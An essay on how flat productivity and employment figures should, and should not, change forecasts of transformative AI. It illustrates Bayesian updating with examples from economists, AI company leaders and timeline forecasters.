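A null result does not prove that transformative AI is far off. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, Baker writes that the data so far give no reason to expect an "earth-shaking" effect on productivity, but allows that a big increase may still come. With that qualification the statement is reasonable, but it does not justify a confident prediction that no such effect will come.

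The mistake gets worse when people count the same evidence repeatedly. If someone with a prior of 30 percent reads 12 studies that find no effect and adjusts for each as in the first example, the estimate falls below 1 percent. But if all 12 cover the same workers in the same years, they provide little more evidence than one study, and the estimate should stay near 23 percent. A study too small to detect a plausible effect should hardly change the estimate.

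A better case for long timelines extrapolates the growth in AI's economic impact. An essay from Epoch AI does this and gets about a decade until AI can do all remote work, but its author expects the trend to slow and therefore gives a median of 20 years. Researchers can check this argument against new data every year, and faster growth in AI's impact would count against it.

The opposite error is to explain away every null result as a lag. An early version of the Danish chatbot study concluded that its results challenge claims of an imminent transformation of the labor market. Pethokoukis (2025) quotes this conclusion and replies that economists would expect exactly such disappointing results from a technology that will transform the economy over time. That is a fair objection to dismissing AI, but the results aren't evidence of a coming transformation either, because an ordinary office tool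 would produce the same ones.

An essay on Read the Sequences uses witch trials to illustrate the problem. If a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Since they would have condemned her either way, her choice wasn't evidence of guilt.

Fortune (2026) reports a suggestion by a contributor to a St. Louis Fed paper that AI's gains may not show up in productivity figures because AI makes its own output nearly worthless. When anyone can produce an animation instantly, nobody pays much for one. This probably happens in some markets, but without further predictions it could explain away flat figures indefinitely. One useful prediction would be that the number of animations, translations or programs people use rises sharply while spending on them does not.

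Lag explanations can also be tested if they specify what is causing the delay. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs finds that investment in AI hardware is rising faster than investment in computers did at the same stage, but investment in reorganizing work is rising more slowly than it did in the 1990s. If slow reorganization is the obstacle, productivity should improve first in firms that have reorganized, and the explanation is wrong if those firms don't improve.

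Two economists have changed their views without mistaking flat figures for a sign that transformative AI is distant, or rising figures for a sign that it is near. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since updated) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt AI in production. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were not yet visible in national figures, but changed that assessment in March 2026 after an upward revision. The revision may suggest that AI has begun to raise productivity. But growth is still in its ordinary range, so the revision gives little reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

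### What believers in short timelines should concede, and when

Flat figures can count against a forecast only if it includes a date and a threshold. In spring 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Goldman Sachs expected a temporary rise of about half a percentage point, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, which fits both forecasts. If it is still below 6 percent in mid-2030, Amodei's warning will not have come true, though he said only that such a rise was possible.

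The threshold also has to be high enough to distinguish transformative AI from ordinary growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, so Brynjolfsson would win even if it averaged only about 0.8 percent a year from now on. But 1.8 percent is below the average since 1947, so his winning would not be a sign of transformative AI.

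Someone might give a 30 percent chance that productivity growth will reach 5 percent a year, the low end of the thresholds for transformative AI, by the end of 2031. The chances below are again illustrative, and each assumes that growth stayed below 3 percent in the previous years too.

| Growth still below 3% in | Chance if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
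| 2027 | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 2028 | 50% | 90% | 17% |
| 2029 | 25% | 90% | 6% |

This person can reasonably dismiss flat figures for 2027, but should have mostly given up the forecast by early 2030, when the figures for 2029 come out. Assuming a longer lag wouldn't justify keeping it, because the forecast is about the economy itself, and if AI takes longer to spread, the transformation also comes later.

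Someone who expects AI to be able to do all cognitive work by the end of 2031, whether or not firms use it, can wait longer before revising that forecast. By Davidson's median estimate, AI that could readily automate a fifth of such work should exist three years earlier, by the end of 2028. With a two-year lag, its effects should be visible by the end of 2030. If the figures are still ordinary in early 2031, this person should concede that the forecast is probably wrong, or that AI's abilities are advancing much more abruptly than Davidson expected. If the figures are flat at the end of 2028, this person should already concede that the models of late 2026 were not enough to transform the economy within two years.

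Some forecasters who expected transformative AI soon have already moved their dates later, based on AI's abilities rather than economic statistics. In 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They later reported that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, according to Second Thoughts. By January 2026 they had moved their forecast for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and they now forecast superintelligence for 2034 (Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

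People who expect AI to escape human control before it changes the economy don't have to revise their timelines because payrolls are flat. But they should concede now that the employment gap among young workers is little evidence for their view. If they think the gap makes an early loss of control more likely, they have to accept that its absence would have made that less likely.
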